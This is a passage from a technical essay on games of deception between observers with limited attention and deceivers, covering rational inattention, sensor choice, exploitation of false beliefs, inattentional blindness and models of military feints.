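Economists explain this behaviour with a theory called rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like an internet connection that carries a fixed number of bits per second. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, points out that even free information can go unused when people have limited capacity to process it. For example, a stock-market investor probably doesn't use all of the vast amount of free news about individual companies.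 People with limited capacity also choose which things to be uncertain about, as well as how uncertain to be.

Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review the theory and give a formula that shows when attention stops altogether. A manager sets a price and would like it to follow some market condition $x$. The manager's uncertainty about $x$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $a$ is how strongly the ideal price responds to $x$, $r$ measures the cost of pricing errors, and $\lambda$ is the price of attention. The best level of attention, from 0 for none to 1 for full, is

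$$\xi = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2ra^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = r = a = 1$, a manager whose variance is 2 has an attention level of 0.75. The level is 0.5 at a variance of 1. It is zero at a variance of 0.5 or below, because the manager is then confident enough about the market not to look at it.

The variance in the formula is the manager's own estimate. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the mathematics works just as well if the estimate is wrong, but that the error can do more damage because it also misdirects attention. They expect the theory to fit repeated decisions best, since people can learn what is worth watching. Drivers, for example, know where to look for road signs, but they are unlikely to pick out the most useful information in time when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins.

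In the pure theory, people can design their own signals, so they never gather information just to distinguish two situations that call for the same action. The observer in the game has only a fixed set of sensors, and the weighted rule can waste them on such distinctions. Karabag and colleagues motivate the rule with a driver who should slow down when the next car in the lane does, whatever the other cars are doing. Suppose the state records whether the next car is braking and whether a car in another lane is speeding, and all four combinations are equally likely. A perfect sensor for either fact lowers the uncertainty about each state from 0.81 to 0.5 bits. The two sensors therefore score the same under any weights, although only the braking sensor can affect what the driver should do. Because the weights apply to whole states, they can exclude a harmless state but not an irrelevant detail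 that occurs in every state.

### What the observer can count on

Even so, the rule comes with a guarantee. Suppose the sensors keep the weighted sum at or below some number $\alpha$ at every stage. If $V^*(s_0)$ is what the observer would earn by always seeing the state, and $v$ is what the observer actually earns on average, then

$$V^*(s_0) - v \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof first bounds the expected loss at a single stage. Choosing the wrong move in state $s$ loses at most $\Delta(s)$, so a state with belief $p$ adds at most $p\,\Delta(s)$ to the expected loss. When $p \le 1/2$, $p$ is at most $h(p)/2$, so the state adds at most $\tfrac12 h(p)\Delta(s)$.

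The observer's belief can exceed one half for at most one state, $q$. If the observer plays the best move for $q$, then $q$ adds no loss. Otherwise, the observer chose a different move because it was better in expectation across the other states. The expected loss at $q$ is then at most the total at stake in those states, $\sum_{s\neq q} p(s)\Delta(s)$, which is at most half their weighted entropy. Losses at the other states add at most the other half, so the expected loss at one stage is at most $\alpha$.

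The argument extends to the whole game by taking an observer who always sees the state and replacing that view with sensors one stage at a time. If the observer relies on sensors only at the opening stage, the loss is at most $\alpha$. Relying on them at the second stage as well adds at most $\gamma\alpha$, the third at most $\gamma^2\alpha$, and so on, so the total loss is at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$.

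The bound can be very loose. Suppose the guard with the hour sensor plays every night against an attacker who chooses afresh each time, with $\gamma = 0.9$. With perfect information, the guard would earn a discounted total of 10. With the sensor, the guard earns 9, so the actual loss is 1, while the bound is 9.4.

The more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only if the observer's belief matches the true distribution of states. In the game, this requires an accurate starting belief and a deceiver who follows the presumed policy. The observer can compute $\alpha$ at every stage, but only from that same belief, which might be wrong.

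### Zero uncertainty and the largest possible loss

Karabag and colleagues use a problem with two states, left and right, to show how badly the guarantee can fail. The observer earns 1 at each stage for a move that matches the state and 0 otherwise. The true state is right, but the observer is certain that it is left. The only sensor gives the same blank reading in both states.

The observer is certain, so the weighted sum is zero, and the guarantee would rule out any loss if the belief were accurate. Instead, the observer plays left forever and earns nothing, a loss of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible in this problem. When $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is 10. An observer who ignored the belief and tossed a coin at every stage would have earned 5 on average.

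Entropy measures how confident the observer is, not whether the observer is correct. When the observer is certain, entropy is already zero, so the rule gives no reason to get better equipment. Even a perfect sensor would not help, because it would report "right", a reading to which the observer had assigned zero probability, and Bayes' rule would then require dividing zero by zero.

The observer's payoffs would also reveal the mistake, since an observer who expected to earn 1 and received 0 would know after one stage that something was wrong. But the belief formulas use only the sensor readings and the observer's own moves, so the model implicitly assumes that the observer can't see the payoffs during the game. That is reasonable for a defender who discovers a data leak only months later, but much less so for a goalkeeper, who sees immediately whether a shot went in.

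### A prediction that assumes someone is watching

The observer in the two-state problem starts with the wrong belief. In the full game, the presumed policy can lead to a wrong belief even if the observer knows the initial state exactly.

In the model, the presumed policy is the deceiver's equilibrium policy for a game in which both players always see the state. In that game, the deceiver has no reason to make a move that an opponent could see and punish at once. The observer therefore expects no such moves and uses the sensor budget elsewhere. But the deceiver then no longer faces immediate punishment for these moves, so the prediction is unsound when the observer relies on it to decide not to watch.

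The equilibrium policies in Kuhn poker do not have this problem, because Kuhn solved the game with the cards hidden. An observer with limited sensors could in principle do the same by finding an equilibrium of the game played with those sensors. That game is much harder to solve, so Karabag and colleagues use only solutions of the fully visible game.

Inattention blindness means having a false belief and not noticing the error. In this model, it can happen because the observer leaves the sensor that would reveal the error switched off, or switches it on but dismisses what it shows.

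### When the telling sensor is off

The guard at the fork chose the hour sensor because the attacker seemed almost certain to take the left-hand road. If the attacker instead takes the right-hand road every night, the guard learns the correct hour, goes left at that hour and wins nothing. The hour sensor never gives a wrong or surprising reading. With the road sensor, the guard would have gone to the correct road every night and matched the hour half the time.

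Given the guard's beliefs, the hour sensor was still the right purchase. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, call this subjectively rational inattention. People attend to what seems useful under their own model, so they often miss the evidence that would contradict it. In the paper's example, a patient wants to know whether a cold medicine works. The patient is sure that colds go away slowly without it, and so tracks recovery times only when taking it. If colds actually clear up just as fast without the medicine, the patient will go on thinking that it helps, even without an opponent to hide the evidence.

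Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that a patient who is wrong about untreated colds, but unsure enough to want to learn more, would track those too and discover the mistake. Similarly, if the guard thought the two roads equally likely, the road and hour sensors would be equally attractive. When the guard gives one road a nine in ten chance, the road sensor is clearly the worse choice.

### When the sensor is on and the reading looks like noise

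An observer can also look in the right place and still not believe the deceiver is there. Suppose the deceiver can be in the middle of a field or at the side. The observer is sure that the deceiver starts in the middle, and assumes that at each stage a deceiver in the middle moves to the side with probability 0.02, while one at the side returns to the middle with probability 0.5. In fact, the deceiver has moved to the side and stays there. The observer's sensor is correct 70% of the time, the same accuracy that Karabag and colleagues use for their sensor.

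Before the first reading, the observer's prediction gives the side a probability of 0.02. The sensor then reports "side", and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.014}{0.308} \approx 0.05.$$

The reading is correct, but the observer puts the chance that it is a sensor error at 95%. If the state were fixed, more readings would soon correct this estimate. But the observer makes a new prediction between readings, and each prediction moves half the probability at the side back to the middle. The table compares this observer with one who gets the same readings from the same sensor but assumes that a deceiver who reaches the side will stay there.

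| Consecutive "side" readings | Belief in "side" if the observer presumes a return half the time | Belief in "side" if the observer presumes the deceiver stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The observer who assumes that the deceiver stays thinks "side" is more likely than not after four readings. The other observer's belief in "side" levels off at about 0.35, however many correct readings arrive in a row. These figures assume that every reading is correct, but a sensor with this accuracy would report "middle" three times in ten, which would lower the belief further.

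Both observers apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first attributes a long run of "side" readings mostly to sensor errors, with a few brief visits to the side. That explanation becomes absurd after twenty readings, but the observer never questions the presumed policy, like the player who mistook a thousand identical moves for tosses of a fair coin. Karabag and colleagues saw the same effect in simulation, where accurate readings of the deceiver's position barely changed the observer's belief.

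The two kinds of blindness can reinforce each other. When the observer gives the side a probability of 0.02, the entropy of its prediction about the side is only 0.14 bits, so a sensor that could remove this uncertainty seems hardly worth using. If the observer uses the sensor anyway but discounts the reading, it stays almost as confident as before and has little more reason to use the sensor next time.

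### The psychologists' version

The term "inattentional blindness" comes from experiments on human vision. According to Simply Psychology's *Inattentional Blindness in Psychology*, Ulric Neisser and colleagues documented the effect in the 1970s, and Irvin Rock, Arien Mack and their co-workers named it in 1992. In a typical experiment by Rock and Mack's group, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On one trial an unexpected shape appeared nearby, and many people said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. In *Inattentional Blindness*, Mack and Rock concluded that people consciously perceive only what they pay attention to. Noba's *Failures of Awareness* describes the best-known demonstration, a film of people passing basketballs, in which half the viewers who were counting passes missed a woman in a gorilla suit who stopped to thump her chest.

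The analogy holds best for why people miss things. In both settings, the task determines where attention goes, and missing something can be a sign of doing the task well. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a picture of a gorilla in a fingerprint and gave professional analysts and novices a matching task. The analysts were more likely to miss the gorilla when it was large. Robson and Tangen think this probably reflects expertise, because the analysts had learned to filter out what didn't matter.

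The comparison with human vision holds less well for what happens to the missed information. A sensor that is off gives the observer no information, but human vision doesn't seem to shut off completely. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 25,000 people, in which those who said they had noticed nothing were asked to guess anyway. In one experiment, 64% of them correctly guessed which side an unexpected line had appeared on, where chance would give 50%. As a group, people were also reluctant to say they had seen something when they were unsure. This looks more like the observer who gets a reading and discounts it, although the experiments tested what people perceive and report, not whether they reason by Bayes' rule.

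The gorilla had no effect on the number of passes, so viewers who missed it could still count correctly. In the game, however, the move that the observer misses changes the payoff, and the deceiver can choose it for that reason.

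## Choosing the move the opponent does not expect

A deceiver who knows what the observer believes can work out the observer's next move and choose the best response to it. Karabag and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for player 2, who sees the true state and wants to minimize player 1's payoff.

### The rule

Once the observer has taken the sensor readings and updated the belief to $b'_t$, the observer's decision rule turns that belief into a mixture of moves, $d^1$. The deceiver does the same calculation to find $d^1$, then chooses the mixture $d^2$ that minimises

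$$\sum_{a^1,a^2} d^1(a^1)\,d^2(a^2)\Big(r(s_t,a^1,a^2)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid a^1,a^2\big]\Big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state, and the observer's belief matters only through $d^1$. $V^*(s_{t+1})$ is the security value of the next state, so the deceiver values the future as if both players will see everything and play their equilibrium policies from the next stage on. (The formula as Karabag and colleagues print it lacks the discount factor $\gamma$, but their definition of the total payoff requires it.)

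Suppose an intruder can strike a building now or wait. If the intruder strikes, the observer loses 10 if the building is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the intruder waits, the observer loses nothing at this stage, but the game moves to a state with a security value of −4, which is worth −3.6 now if $\gamma = 0.9$. If the observer, given its belief, guards the building with probability 0.62, it loses 3.8 on average from a strike, so the intruder strikes. Without the discount factor, the intruder would compare 3.8 with 4 and wrongly wait.

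The intruder does not need to randomise, because it already knows the observer's mixed strategy, and some single move is always at least as good a reply as any mixture of moves. In matching pennies, by contrast, players randomise because the opponent might predict their moves.

### Why the deceiver does no worse than the security value

Karabag and colleagues prove that the rule never leaves the observer with more than the security value, on average. By Shapley's method, the security value of a state $s$ is the value of a small matrix game that includes the discounted future:

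$$V^*(s) = \max_{d^1}\min_{d^2}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a^1,a^2)+\gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

The maximum is what an observer who knows the state can get with the best mixture for it. An observer who chooses by belief might pick that mixture or a worse one, but can't pick a better one. So when the deceiver gives the best reply,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)+\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\le V^*(s_t).$$

That settles a single stage. For the whole game, let $\nu_T$ be the observer's expected total if the deceiver follows the rule for $T$ stages, after which both players see the state and play their equilibrium policies. With no stages of deception, $\nu_0 = V^*(s_0)$. One more stage of deception replaces $V^*(s_T)$ with the left-hand side of the inequality above, which is no larger, so $\nu_{T+1} \le \nu_T$. As $T$ grows, discounting shrinks whatever comes after stage $T$ to nothing, and $\nu_T$ approaches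 the observer's true expected total $\nu$. Therefore $\nu \le V^*(s_0)$. (The appendix to the paper argues the same way, but its last line has the inequality backwards.)

The proof does not depend on how the observer arrived at $d^1$, so the belief could be slightly or wildly wrong. If the belief is certain and correct, the observer plays the equilibrium mixture, and the deceiver's best reply earns exactly the security value.

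The guarantee gives the rule no advantage over the deceiver's equilibrium policy, which also holds the observer to $V^*(s_0)$ or less and requires no knowledge of the observer. The rule is attractive because it might gain more, but the proof doesn't show that it will. In principle, the rule could even do worse than the equilibrium policy against the same observer, by taking a small gain now with a move that reveals the true state, when keeping the observer confused would have been worth more later.

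Rollout, a related planning method, does have the stronger guarantee. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes a planner that starts from a base policy and picks the best current move assuming that the base policy takes over afterwards. Under some assumptions, the result is never worse than the base policy. A deceiver could get the same guarantee by valuing the future at what the equilibrium policy would actually earn against this observer. But that value depends on the observer's belief as well as on the state, so it is much harder to compute than $V^*$.

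### What the deceiver has to know

Rollout's guarantee also depends on perfect knowledge of how the system will respond to each move. In a game of deception, the system includes the observer. To compute $d^1$, the deceiver must know the observer's starting belief, presumed policy, sensor rule and decision rule, as well as every reading the observer has received and every move it has made.

The defender's sensor readings are probably the hardest information for the intruder to get. A noisy sensor makes random errors, so even an intruder with an identical sensor can't tell what the defender's sensor displayed. An intruder without the readings could track how likely each possible reading was and reply to the defender's average mixture. The proof still works, since an average of mixtures is a mixture, though the intruder would usually gain less.

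The proof fails if the deceiver's model of the observer is wrong, because the best reply to the wrong $d^1$ can be a very bad reply to the real one. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows how large the loss can be in Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, by testing players that try to profit from an opponent's departures from equilibrium. One method built a cautious statistical model of the opponent and immediately played the best response to that model. Against an opponent whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, it scored −0.66 chips per hand.

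Li and Huang also tried a compromise in which the player prepares for an opponent who follows the model only part of the time and can otherwise do anything. Against one opponent, a response that gave the model half the weight kept 46% of the gain from a full best response with only 6% of the risk, measured by how much a perfectly informed opponent could win against the response. Karabag and colleagues' deceiver does not allow for error in this way.

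### The left-right game

Karabag and colleagues illustrate the deception with a game in which the deceiver makes only one real choice. At the start, the deceiver goes left or right and stays on that side. The position also has a row, up or down, which the deceiver doesn't choose. From the next stage on, the observer picks one of two moves at every stage, here called A and B, and earns a payoff only if the move is correct for the position:

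| Deceiver's side | Correct move if up | Correct move if down | Payoff per stage for the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | B | 1 |
| Right | B | A | $1-\varepsilon$ |

If both players can see the position, the observer always makes the correct move, and the deceiver should go right because the observer earns less there. The security value is $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Karabag and colleagues don't assign numbers to $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, but with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the security value is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

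Now suppose the observer has two perfect sensors, one for the row and one for the side, but can use only one per stage. If the observer presumes that the deceiver went right, only the row is left to find out, and the side sensor seems useless. So the observer reads the row and expects to earn 8.1.

If the deceiver went left, the observer still reads the row correctly, and the readings fit the observer's expectations perfectly. But the correct move for each row is reversed on the left, so the observer makes the wrong move at every stage and earns nothing.

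Going left carries a risk, since an observer who noticed it would earn 9. The deceiver is therefore risking 0.9 to gain 8.1. If the observer notices at once with probability $p$ and otherwise never does, going left leaves the observer with an average of $9p$. This is less than 8.1 when $p < 0.9$. In symbols, going left pays when

$$p\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} < (1-\varepsilon)\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or}\qquad p < 1-\varepsilon.$$

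This threshold follows directly from the payoffs Karabag and colleagues use, though they don't derive it. The threshold is high because left is only slightly worse than right when the observer can see the deceiver. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.6, the deceiver would need a better than 60% chance of going unnoticed.

The threshold also assumes that the observer gets only one chance to notice. If the observer can notice at every stage, and plays correctly after noticing, going left benefits the deceiver only if the probability of being noticed at each stage is below about 47%. An observer who usually misses the deceiver at any one stage will still probably notice before long, but going left can benefit the deceiver anyway because the early stages count most.

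### Missing information and false expectation

The observer in this game loses 8.1 because it cannot see which side the deceiver took and is sure the deceiver went right. We can separate these two causes by considering a more careful observer that has only the row sensor, never sees the payoffs during the game, and treats both sides as possible. Karabag and colleagues do not solve this case, but the calculation is short.

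Suppose the deceiver goes left with probability $q$. Knowing the row, the observer can make the move that is correct on the left, which earns $q$ per stage on average, or the move that is correct on the right, which earns $0.9(1-q)$. The deceiver does best to make these equal:

$$q = 0.9(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{0.9}{1.9} \approx 0.474.$$

Either move then earns the observer 0.474 per stage. The observer can also guarantee that amount against any deceiver by betting on left with probability 0.474 and on right otherwise. This strategy earns 0.474 on average if the deceiver went left, and $0.9 \times 0.526 \approx 0.474$ if the deceiver went right. The observer learns nothing about the side as the game goes on, so the same calculation holds at every stage. The discounted total is $0.474 \times 9 \approx 4.26$.

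| Observer | Deceiver | Observer's total |
|---|---|---|
| sees the side and the row | goes left | 9 |
| sees the side and the row | goes right | 8.1 |
| sees only the row, allows for either side | goes left 47% of the time | 4.26 |
| sees only the row, is sure of right | goes left | 0 |

By this account, the observer loses $8.1 - 4.26 = 3.84$ to missing information and another 4.26 to false expectations. The deceiver gains the 3.84 in the same way a poker player profits from hidden cards, and could publish the 47% figure and still gain it. The other 4.26 would disappear if the observer learned the true policy.

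The value 4.26 is a fair benchmark because it is the value of a properly posed game in which one player sees everything and the other doesn't. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020) studies how to solve such games in general.

The split between missing information and false expectation depends on the observer's equipment, though. In the original game, the observer can switch sensors between stages. An observer who reads the side at the first stage and guesses the row by tossing a coin loses half of one stage's payoff on average. After that, the observer knows the side and needs only the row sensor. This plan guarantees about 7.7 in total, so missing information accounts for at most 0.4 of the loss and false expectation for at least 7.7.

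The observer skips this one easy check because it already feels certain and plans with the $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ shortcut. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) warns that this shortcut is poorly suited to problems where success depends on deliberately gathering information.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The deceiver's own rule never produces this trick. Both opening moves have an immediate payoff of zero, so only the security values of the next states matter. Moving left leads to a state worth 10 to an observer who can see it, or 9 after discounting. Moving right leads to a state worth 9, or 8.1 after discounting. Under the rule, the deceiver therefore moves right, as it would under the equilibrium policy.

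Going left helps the deceiver only if the observer is still mistaken at the next stage and later stages. A rule that assumes the observer sees perfectly from the next stage on ignores this possibility. Karabag and colleagues note that a deceiver who plans two steps ahead would go left, because the plan would include one stage at which the observer makes the wrong move.

That isn't quite true for every choice of numbers. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, going left gives the observer nothing at the first two stages, and then a state worth 10, which discounting reduces to $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. Going right also gives 8.1, so two-step planning only produces a tie. With a three-step plan, the observer's total after a left move falls to $0.729 \times 10 = 7.29$, and the deceiver clearly prefers left. In general, a plan of $T$ steps favours left when

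$$\gamma^{T-1} < 1-\varepsilon.$$

For $T = 2$, the condition is $\gamma < 1-\varepsilon$. If later payoffs count for more, the deceiver has to plan further ahead, because each stage of confusion is a smaller part of the total. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the deceiver has to plan 12 steps.

The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the plan, because the deceiver has to consider every combination of moves, states and readings. With ten states, four moves for each player and one sensor with two possible readings, a single stage can unfold in 320 ways, two stages in about 100,000 and three in about 33 million. Karabag and colleagues chose the one-step rule for this reason and left longer plans to future work.

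Other researchers have looked further ahead in related games. In *Multi-agent Deception in Attack-Defense Stochastic Game* (2020), Li had a deceptive team of defenders simulate several steps of play against an attacker with incomplete information. In Li's experiments, the team got a higher payoff than with an equilibrium strategy for games of incomplete information, and took less time to compute its moves. *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2023) plans over the game together with a model of what the opponent perceives.

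### Defending a line

The one-step rule works much better in Karabag and colleagues' main experiment. An attacker on an 11 by 11 grid tries to reach the top row as far as possible from a defender, who can move only sideways along that row. The attacker can step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonal ones. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the player stays put. The game ends when the attacker reaches the top row, and the defender then loses one point for every column between them. The discount factor is 0.99.

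The defender is the observer and has two sensors, one for the attacker's column and one for the row, but can use only one at each stage. Each sensor is correct 70% of the time and otherwise reports a neighbouring position.

Karabag and colleagues simulated 1,000 games for each of two attackers and compared the results with the value of the game under perfect observation:

| What the defender sees | What the attacker does | Defender's return |
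|---|---|---|
| everything | follows the equilibrium policy | −0.894 |
| one sensor per stage | follows the equilibrium policy | −0.958 |
| one sensor per stage | exploits the defender's beliefs | −2.876 |

Karabag and colleagues do not convert these returns into distances, but we can do so roughly. An attacker who climbs at every stage needs about 11 stages to cover the ten rows, and discounting over that time multiplies the final gap by about 0.894. The average gaps are then about 1.0, 1.07 and 3.2 columns. Poor sight hardly widens the gap while the attacker follows the presumed policy, but the average gap triples when the attacker departs from it.

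The deception depends on when the attacker moves sideways. Under the equilibrium policy, the attacker goes straight up at first, because a defender who could see an early sideways move would have time to match it. The attacker makes its random sideways moves near the end, when the defender can't catch up. A defender who presumes this policy is confident of the attacker's column early on and uses the sensor budget on the row. In the simulations, the defender rarely used the column sensor before about the sixth stage.

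The deceiver moves sideways in those stages. By the time the defender starts checking the column, the attacker may already be near the edge while the defender still believes the attacker is in the middle. The column sensor then often gives the right position, but the defender takes the readings for noise. The defender's belief improves with more readings, but too late to be much use. A defender in the middle who learns at stage eight that the attacker is at the edge has about three stages left and five columns to cover.

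A one-step rule finds this deception because a step to the side immediately improves the attacker's position if the defender doesn't follow. The defender would still have a gap to close even if it saw everything from the next stage on. The rule misses the deception in the left-right game because the deceiver has to accept a worse position first and benefits from the confusion only later.

The rule can't profit until the defender has made a mistake, and at the start the defender knows where the attacker is. The first sideways moves probably tie with going straight up. If a defender with perfect sight would have time to match an early diagonal step, that step is no worse for the attacker, and the rule may choose either. After the attacker takes a step the defender doesn't see, the defender's belief about the attacker's position is wrong, and the rule can exploit it.

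Unlike the left-right calculation, this experiment doesn't separate the effect of missing information from that of false expectation. The defender earns −0.958 when its presumption is correct. Karabag and colleagues don't report what a cautious defender could guarantee with the same sensors, which could be a good deal worse, since any defender with poor sensors is open to some surprises. The extra loss of 1.9 comes from the attacker's deviation, but an unknown share of it might have been unavoidable.

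### Random games

To check that the result did not depend on the layout of one grid, Karabag and colleagues generated 100 games with random transition probabilities, payoffs (between 0 and 1) and sensor accuracies. Each game had ten states, four moves per player, ten sensors with two possible readings each, and a discount factor of 0.9. The observer knew the starting state.

They gave the observer five ways of getting information:

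- seeing the state perfectly
- choosing sensors by the weighted rule, which takes the stakes into account
- choosing sensors by plain entropy
- choosing sensors at random
- using no sensors and relying on the presumed policy alone

The simulations paired each observer with two deceivers, one that followed the equilibrium policy and one that exploited the observer's beliefs, and ran each pairing 100 times. The observer earned the most when it could see everything, and more sensors helped. The weighted rule beat both plain entropy and random choice. The deceiver did better by exploiting the observer's beliefs than by following the equilibrium policy under every kind of imperfect perception, but the two deceivers played identically when the observer could see everything. This comparison matters because the proof covers only the security value and leaves open whether the belief-exploiting policy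 beats the equilibrium policy.

The random games test breadth more than lasting deception. Because their transitions are random, the next state could be almost anything regardless of what the players do, so the observer's old mistakes about the state soon stop mattering. In the line defence, by contrast, the attacker's column carries over from stage to stage, so an undetected lead can grow. Some of the deceiver's gain in the random games must also come from knowing the state when the observer doesn't, which would help even if the observer were right about the deceiver's policy.

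### Is the observer too easy to fool?

An obvious objection to Karabag and colleagues' model is that its observer is bound to lose. The deceiver knows exactly how the observer reasons, while the observer never suspects that the deceiver might depart from the presumed policy. An observer who understood the deceiver's rule would expect early sideways moves and look for them.

There is evidence that an opponent can defeat this kind of deception with a little learning. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent travels to a secret destination while an observer tries to guess it from the first part of the route. After each trip, the observer learns the full route and the true destination and updates its model. Planning methods designed for an observer who never learns failed against this one. Adjusting the agent's route after every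 trip helped somewhat, but the agent was always responding to an observer who had already improved.

The defence of the model is that attention is limited, and people often fail to think through what this implies for their opponents. Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, tested this with a trading game. Two players each accept or reject a deal that will benefit one of them and hurt the other. If neither knows who will benefit, both should accept, because the deal is worth taking on average. But if one player can find out, that player will accept only the deals that benefit them, so the other should reject every deal.

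Spurlino had the players do an attention task to learn about the deal and made the task easy or hard for each of them. Players should have been warier of an opponent with an easy task, who is more dangerous, but the vast majority did not change their behaviour. They did adjust when Spurlino replaced the opponent with a computer that followed a known strategy. Players could respond to an opponent's behaviour once they knew it, but struggled to work out how the opponent's information would affect it.

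That is close to the observer's mistake, but Spurlino's players overlooked what the opponent could see, whereas Karabag and colleagues' observer overlooks how the opponent will exploit what the observer can't see. Spurlino also discusses contrary evidence from experiments by Almog and Martin and by de Clippel and Rozen. In Almog and Martin's experiment, inattentive buyers, whose situation is closer to the observer's, adjusted their attention sensibly to a seller's motives for deceiving them. So people in a simple game may well be harder to fool than the model assumes. The defence is more convincing for complicated games, where working out the opponent's incentives takes a lot of computation.

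Vision research also offers some support. In Nartker and colleagues' experiment with the unexpected line, 29% of people reported nothing unusual. But such experiments depend on surprise. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* points out that people led to expect something unusual will set aside some attention for it, so researchers are no longer studying inattentional blindness.

Guards always know that intruders may come, because that is why the job exists. The guard in the model also has a definite idea of how the opponent will behave. The model's realism depends on whether a guard would set aside some attention in case that idea is wrong. In the left-right game, reading the side sensor once would have been enough.

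## Feints, planted evidence and hidden goals against a reasoning opponent

The observer in Karabag and colleagues' model never considers that the deceiver might depart from the presumed policy. A warier observer works out what the deceiver would gain by misleading it and interprets the evidence with that in mind. Deceivers can still gain against such an observer, and game theorists have calculated how much in models of military feints, camouflage and journeys to a secret destination. In most of these models the observer knows the deceiver's policy, so the deceiver gains in the way a poker player does by bluffing.

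### Dividing a force between two locations

Hendricks and McAfee study an attacker who divides a force between two locations and knows which one matters more. The defender doesn't know, but receives a signal that points to one of the locations, and then divides a force of the same size between them. The more of its force the attacker sends to a location, the more likely the signal is to point there. The signal is certain to point to a location that gets the attacker's whole force, and equally likely to point to either if the attacker splits the force evenly.

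In the simplest case only one location, the target, matters, and the defender starts out thinking that either could be the target. Let $x$ be the share of its force that the attacker sends to the target, and $p(x)$ the chance that the signal points there. The defender puts a share $y$ of its own force wherever the signal points and $1-y$ at the other location. The attacker's payoff is its share at the target minus the defender's average share there:

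$$x - \big[p(x)\,y + (1-p(x))(1-y)\big].$$

The remaining $1-x$ of the attacker's force is the feint. Its only use is to make the signal less accurate, so an attacker will divert force to a feint only if it works at least some of the time. Hendricks and McAfee's business example is the oil producers who built a pipeline in the 1870s to get around Standard Oil's control of transport. They commissioned fake surveys so that Standard Oil would not know which route to block.

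The game is not quite zero-sum, because the attacker loses by diverting troops and the defender doesn't gain the same amount. But the defender doesn't control $x$, so a risk-neutral defender, who cares only about the average result, makes the same choices as in a zero-sum game.

The attacker's best plan depends on how quickly a diversion spoils the signal. Hendricks and McAfee call a signal noisy if $p(x)$ is closer to one half than $x$ is, and revealing if it is further away. Two made-up formulas show the difference:

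| Share sent to the target | Noisy signal, $p = \tfrac12 + 4(x-\tfrac12)^3$ | Revealing signal, $p = 3x^2 - 2x^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | points to the target 100% of the time | 100% |
| 90% | 76% | 97% |
| 79% | 60% | 89% |
| 25% | 44% | 16% |

With the noisy signal, a small feint is worthwhile because diverting a tenth of the force cuts the signal's accuracy from 100% to 76%. The attacker does best to divert 21%, which cuts the accuracy to 60%. Diverting more would lose more than it gains. The attacker can do this every time, because even a defender who knows about the feint does best to follow the signal. A risk-neutral defender sends its whole force where the signal points, and the attacker's payoff is about $0.79 - 0.60 = 0.19$.

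With the revealing signal, diverting a tenth of the force achieves almost nothing, but if the attacker sends only a quarter of its force to the target, the signal points to the wrong place 84% of the time. If the attacker always did this, the defender could go wherever the signal did not point, so the attacker has to randomise. Against a risk-neutral defender, it sends everything to the target 41% of the time and a quarter of its force the other 59%. Hendricks and McAfee call an attack with the smaller force a stealth attack.

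These proportions make the signal right half the time, so the defender learns nothing from it. The defender must still put 17/18 of its force where the signal points. If it ignored the signal and split its force evenly, the attacker would attack all-out every time and win by a margin of one half. At 17/18, the all-out attack earns the attacker 1/18. The stealth attack earns the same, because a quarter of the attacker's force meets an average of 7/36 of the defender's.

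Hendricks and McAfee prove that this pattern is general. A fixed plan can be an equilibrium only if the signal is noisy. The attacker then sends most of its force to the more important location. If the signal is revealing, the attacker randomises between sending all its force there and sending less than half. They read the Normandy landings as an example of the noisy case. Their example of the revealing case is an American football play in which the blockers and running backs all go one way while the quarterback hides the ball and jogs off alone the other way.

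### Why a sharper signal can help the attacker

An attacker would like most of all to act in secret, and in the noisy regime more noise generally helps. (Hendricks and McAfee prove this only for a risk-neutral defender.) In the revealing regime the attacker prefers a sharper signal. The table gives the attacker's payoff against a risk-neutral defender, from the noisiest signal to the sharpest:

| Signal | Share the attacker sends to the target | Attacker's payoff |
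|---|---|---|
| almost pure noise | nearly everything | 0.50 |
| noisy example | 79% | 0.19 |
| $p(x) = x$ | many splits do equally well | 0 |
| revealing example | everything or 25%, at random | 0.06 |
| almost always finds the larger force | everything or just under 50%, at random | 0.25 |

In the lower half of the table, the defender does worse with a sharper signal, even though better information should not hurt a player in a zero-sum game. The sharper signal gives better information about where the larger force is, but the defender needs to know which location matters. When the larger force is the feint, a sharper signal misleads the defender more reliably. It also reduces the share of its force that the attacker must divert to mislead the defender, from three quarters in the revealing example to slightly more than half with the sharpest signal.

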